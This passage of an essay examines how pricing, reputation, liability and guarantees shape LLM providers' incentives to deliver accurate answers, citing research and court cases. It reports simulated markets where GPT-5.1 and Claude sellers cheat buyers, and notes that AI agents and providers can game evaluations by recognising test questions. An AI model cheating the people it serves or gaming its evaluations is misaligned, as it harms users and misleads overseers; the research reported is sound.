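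Lean avoids much of this because anyone can rerun the same code on their own computer. For other checkers, a customer can plant errors and count how many the checker finds. If it finds all 20 planted errors, she can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar errors. The model's own errors may differ from the planted ones, particularly errors that the checker is also prone to, so people still need to check a sample of the approved answers.

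## Prices, reputation and liability as incentives for providers

The provider that chooses a checker also decides which model answers a question and how much computing to use on it. The shop owner can't reward the model for a right answer or fine it for a wrong one. But the provider wants her money and wants to avoid lawsuits, so, unlike its model, it can have reasons to be careful.

### Paying by the token or by the month

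Businesses usually pay for a model's output by the token, whether or not the output is correct. At $10 per million tokens, a provider earns half a cent for a 500-token answer, even if the answer cites a court decision that doesn't exist. If the provider spent a cent checking the answer, it would lose money on the sale. The price of a monthly subscription doesn't depend on accuracy either. The provider earns nothing extra for any single answer, so it saves money by keeping answers short and cheap to produce, as long as customers renew.

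In Holmstrom's model, a flat fee works only if the principal can see the agent's effort. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a user who pays by the token can't even verify how many tokens she bought. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much. Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider that advertises a price per token 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns just as much per answer, and its lower advertised price attracts customers.

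If providers had to publish the probability of each token, customers could contest splits that the model would almost never produce. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally intractable in general, but Artola Velasco and colleagues found a shortcut that works well enough to be profitable. With a small Llama model set to produce unusually varied text, the shortcut inflated token counts by up to 11.2%, but by only 0.28% when the model excluded unlikely tokens more strictly. These results show that providers could overcharge this way but are not evidence that any do.

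They also show that a provider loses this incentive only if it charges by the character. Charging this way would stop miscounting but not padding, because a longer answer would still earn the provider more and, as Steyvers and colleagues found, make readers more confident.

Models that reason before they answer make the bill even harder to check, because providers charge for reasoning that the user doesn't see in full. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a 326-token answer with 2,624 tokens of reasoning behind it. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a provider could inflate such a bill by overstating the token count or by adding irrelevant material to the reasoning. Publishing the reasoning would not prevent the padding, because the extra tokens would actually be in the text.

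### Getting a cheaper model than the one advertised

A provider could also answer with a cheaper model than the one its customer chose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that customers have trouble detecting this because they can't inspect the model or the computers it runs on. The provider can also switch models for only some requests, chosen at random.

The clearest evidence concerns unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell. They found 187 research papers that had used these services. They tested the 24 models offered by three of the services, using a method that recognises a model by its characteristic answers, and 11 failed the test. On a set of medical questions,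 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

This kind of test gives only probable identifications, and unstable service may explain some of the poor results. The findings also don't cover the other 14 resellers or the official providers. But researchers are better placed than most customers to test a model, and 187 papers still used services whose source the researchers couldn't verify.

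A reseller that passes one test can change models the next day, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap test that customers could repeat. It also estimates what share of requests went to a different model.

### Paying for measured quality

Economists' usual answer to hidden action is payment by result. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. In their scheme, the customer runs an automatic test on each answer and pays according to the score, but can never charge the provider for a bad answer.

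Suppose an answer costs the provider 3 cents to produce with its best model and 1 cent with a cheaper one, and that their answers pass the test 90% and 70% of the time. The customer pays *t* for a pass and nothing for a failure. Using the better model costs the provider 2 cents more and raises its chance of payment by 20 percentage points, so it has a reason to do so only if

*t* ≥ (3 − 1)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 10 cents.

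The customer then pays 9 cents on average for an answer that costs 3 cents to produce. If the cheaper model passed 80% of the time, *t* would have to be 20 cents and the average payment 18 cents. The closer the two models are in quality, the more she has to pay to make sure she gets the better one. This is why, in the paper's calculations for two sets of programming problems, the contract was more expensive for the easier set, where the large model's lead was smaller.

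Customers rarely know what an answer costs the provider. Saig and colleagues therefore design contracts that work for any costs up to a known limit. This raised the payment by about 15% on the programming problems. That figure comes from Llama 2 and Code Llama models and rough estimates of energy costs, so it may differ for current products.

The bigger difficulty is finding a good test. Code can be judged by whether it passes its tests, but Saig and colleagues relied on scores from GPT-4 to judge conversations. A provider paid more for higher scores would profit from anything that raised its scores, including persuasive errors. If the shop owner could reliably check whether a decision supports her claim, she would have little need to buy the answer.

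### Customers who leave

Customers can also punish a provider by taking their business away. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, study a market in which sellers buy answers from model developers, check them without customers seeing, and resell them. If an answer is a hallucination, the customer notices and leaves for good. A seller can save money by not checking, but risks losing the profit on every later sale to that customer.

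Without checking, an answer is wrong with probability *h*₀. An effort of *e* reduces this to *h* = *h*₀ × exp(−*βe*), where *β* measures how well checking works. The seller keeps checking if

*c*(*e*) ≤ *δ* × (*h*₀ − *h*) × *V*,

where *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort, *V* is the future profit from keeping the customer, and *δ* is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

In the paper's numerical example, *h*₀ is 20%, *β* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.95 and *c*(*e*) is *e*²/8. An effort of 1 costs 0.125 per answer and cuts the error rate to about 10%. The seller will make this effort only if keeping the customer is worth at least 1.31, which requires a price of about 0.36. That price covers 0.05 for the model's answer and 0.125 for checking, leaving a profit of 0.19. Without that profit, the seller would lose no money if the customer left, and so would have no reason to check. If future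 sales didn't matter, the seller wouldn't check and competition would push the price down to 0.05.

Sellers check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from an error. In the example, sellers also switch to a better model once such customers make up about a quarter of the market. This model is wrong 13% of the time before checking and costs sellers 0.30 per answer. The theory therefore predicts more careful and more expensive services in fields such as law and medicine.

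This assumes that customers notice every error, which is doubtful for a credence good. If they notice only a fifth, as the shop owner did when she didn't check, skipping the check drives away a fifth as many customers, so each has to be worth five times as much to the seller. The price would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.63 to sustain the same effort. If customers noticed one error in twenty, the price would have to be about 1.61, but an answer is worth only about 0.75 to the less demanding customers in the example. No price would sustain the effort if customers never noticed errors.

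Because customers notice only some errors, a seller also has less reason to remove the rest. It can keep most of its customers by eliminating citations to invented court decisions, which a quick search exposes, while doing little about citations to real decisions that depended on the terms of a different lease.

Leaving after one error is also a severe reaction when every provider makes mistakes. A customer who thinks less of a model after an error may still prefer it to the alternatives.

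Customers together notice more errors than any one of them does alone, so shared ratings could strengthen the incentive. But anyone can write a rating without having bought anything. *AgentValve* (Xiong et al., 2026) examined public registries in which AI agents rate one another and found that over 98% of the records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

The threat also works only on sellers that expect to stay in business under the same name. A company like Google has far more to lose than an anonymous reseller. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who gave no clear information about their identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the services had already closed.

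### Simulated markets for expert services

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) also has language models play both sides of a market for credence goods, using a standard laboratory game with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a minor treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

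In the first version, sellers can do and charge what they like. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment she got, so the seller can't bill her for the other one. Under liability, the seller has to solve her problem. The table shows the share of buyers who went to a seller in a one-round game, including results from Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*.

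| Sellers and buyers | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 on both sides, sellers with no stated goal | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 on both sides, sellers told to maximise their own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People on both sides | 66% | about two-thirds | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given data on human trades, selling to people | 47% | about two-thirds | 77% |

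Verifiability alone didn't restore trade between the Claude models because a buyer who sees which treatment she got still doesn't know whether she needed the other one. In theory, prices can solve this, because a seller who charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. But the Claude sellers mostly set prices that made the minor treatment more profitable, and charged more than 3 for it. At a price of 4, a buyer who expects to get the minor treatment every time earns 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average, which is less than the 1.6 she gets by staying out.

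Erlei also told some Claude sellers to maximise the total payoff of both sides. These sellers set prices that made the two treatments equally profitable, and they were honest with buyers. The Claude buyers still didn't buy, apparently because they didn't trust a seller who had no positive incentive to be honest.

People trusted sellers more readily. Without any rule, about two-thirds of human buyers still went to a human seller, although roughly 30% of human sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer. Fewer people bought from Claude under the same condition. Under verifiability, though, a version of Claude with data from 300 human trades attracted as many buyers as human sellers did. It charged 4 and 8, copying the human habit of making both treatments equally profitable. It then gave every buyer the minor treatment, although it earned no more from that than from the major one.

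In the markets that Erlei and Meub ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered, but GPT-5.1 sellers still cheated nearly every time unless instructed to care about fairness or total welfare. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had no consistent benefit. It lowered buyers' combined earnings from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have made by staying out, when sellers pursued their own payoff, but raised them from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal. The buyers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. This is a problem for the reputation model, which relies on customers leaving sellers who cheat.

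These simulations are weak evidence about people. Under verifiability, sellers with no stated goal attracted none of the Claude buyers and all of the GPT-5.1 buyers, so the choice of model can determine the result. Results also differ between the experiments with people. Verifiability made almost no difference in Erlei's, but in the 2011 laboratory experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, it increased the gains from trade from 13% to 34% of the possible total. The simulations are more informative about what could happen if people let language models buy and sell for them.

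Liability worked in every version, but the experimenters enforced it perfectly. The sellers always knew what was wrong and could not leave a problem unsolved, whereas a real court has to find out what happened. Liability didn't prevent overcharging. When people bought from Claude without any training data, the four sellers together earned 12.4 on average and the four buyers 7.6.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

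Judges generally hold the person who files a court document responsible if it cites decisions that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred rulings that dealt with invented material. Such fines give lawyers more reason to check a model's answers, which they can do easily by looking up the decisions, but the model's developer pays no part of the fines.

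Erlei mentions two more cases from 2023, which ended without fines. In *Harber v HMRC*, a British taxpayer without a lawyer cited nine invented decisions in her appeal against a tax penalty. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false, but she lost the appeal. In *United States v. Cohen*, Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, found three invented decisions with Google's Bard and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them. The courts and opposing parties spent time on these citations, and the developers didn't have to compensate them.

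A company that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable for what the chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, although the policy on another page of the site did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the man about C$650 in damages. It did not expect him to check one part of the website against another. The ruling gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots say about company policies, which companies can do far more easily than their customers can.

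Developers have had mixed results in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong and he soon found out that the claim was false. A general warning does little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it helped OpenAI avoid liability. In the same year, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Both disputes were about harm to the subject of a false statement, so they don't settle whether the shop owner could recover money she lost by relying on one.

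Even a small chance of such a claim could change what a provider does. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer loses the provider $4 in goodwill and the shop owner $2,000. If the model is right 90% of the time, a 50-cent check that finds 80% of its errors saves the provider only 0.1 × 0.8 × $4 = 32 cents on average. The provider therefore skips the check, even though it would save the shop owner $160. If customers recovered their full loss in one case out of a hundred, an error would cost the provider $24 on average. The check would then save the provider $1.92, so the provider would pay for it.

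Making the provider pay for every error would have drawbacks. If nobody checked the answers, the provider of the 90% model would owe an average of $200 for each question like the shop owner's, far more than a typical monthly fee. It would probably refuse such questions or charge as much as a lawyer. The shop owner would also have less reason to compare the judgment with her lease, and she may be the only one who can.

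### Disclosure, outside tests and guarantees

Akerlof's argument about used cars suggests that publishing reliable information about quality would let providers charge more for better models, which would reward accuracy without the need for a court. The 97.5% model saves the shop owner $40 per answer compared with the 90% model, so she should be glad to pay a dollar more for it. But if she can't tell which model is which, she won't pay more for either, and a provider that spends the extra dollar on accuracy can't get it back.

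Another part of Erlei's experiment supports this. Human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, they favoured sellers whose models maximised the total payoff of both sides, and these markets did better than markets with only people. The gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. The buyers could rely on what they saw because the experimenter vouched for it. Buyers would have little reason to believe a provider's own description of its model unless someone could check it.

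Independent testers can do that checking, but a published score gives providers something to optimise for. Chishti (2026), in *AgentReputation*, warns that AI agents can optimise strategically against the procedures used to evaluate them, and that skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to a better model than its customers get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* analyses this kind of evasion as one of its scenarios.

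Testers can make both tricks harder by keeping their questions secret, replacing them often and submitting them through ordinary customer accounts. A target also does less damage when the easiest way for a provider to reach it is to get better at the kind of question the customer asks. A score from a secret test on commercial leases would therefore be more useful to the shop owner than a general score.

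Under a guarantee, the provider pays the customer when the work fails. This can be much cheaper for the customer than paying only for good results. In the earlier example, she had to pay 10 cents for a pass and nothing for a failure, or 9 cents on average. With a guarantee, she could pay 4 cents for a pass and receive 6 cents for a failure. The difference between a pass and a failure is still 10 cents, so the provider has the same incentive to use the better model, but her average payment falls to 3 cents, which just covers the provider's cost.

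Guarantees also help customers tell which providers have more accurate models. If customers could prove every error, a promise of $100 per error would cost a provider an average of $2.50 per answer if its model is right 97.5% of the time, and $10 if its model is right 90% of the time. The provider of the less accurate model would therefore be reluctant to match the promise.

In practice, a guarantee covers only errors that the customer can prove. A provider could safely promise $100 for each invented court decision, because a search of the court's database would settle most claims. It would be much less willing to guarantee that a real decision helps the shop owner, since that depends on her lease and how a judge interprets it. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but that promise doesn't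 compensate anyone for a wrong answer.
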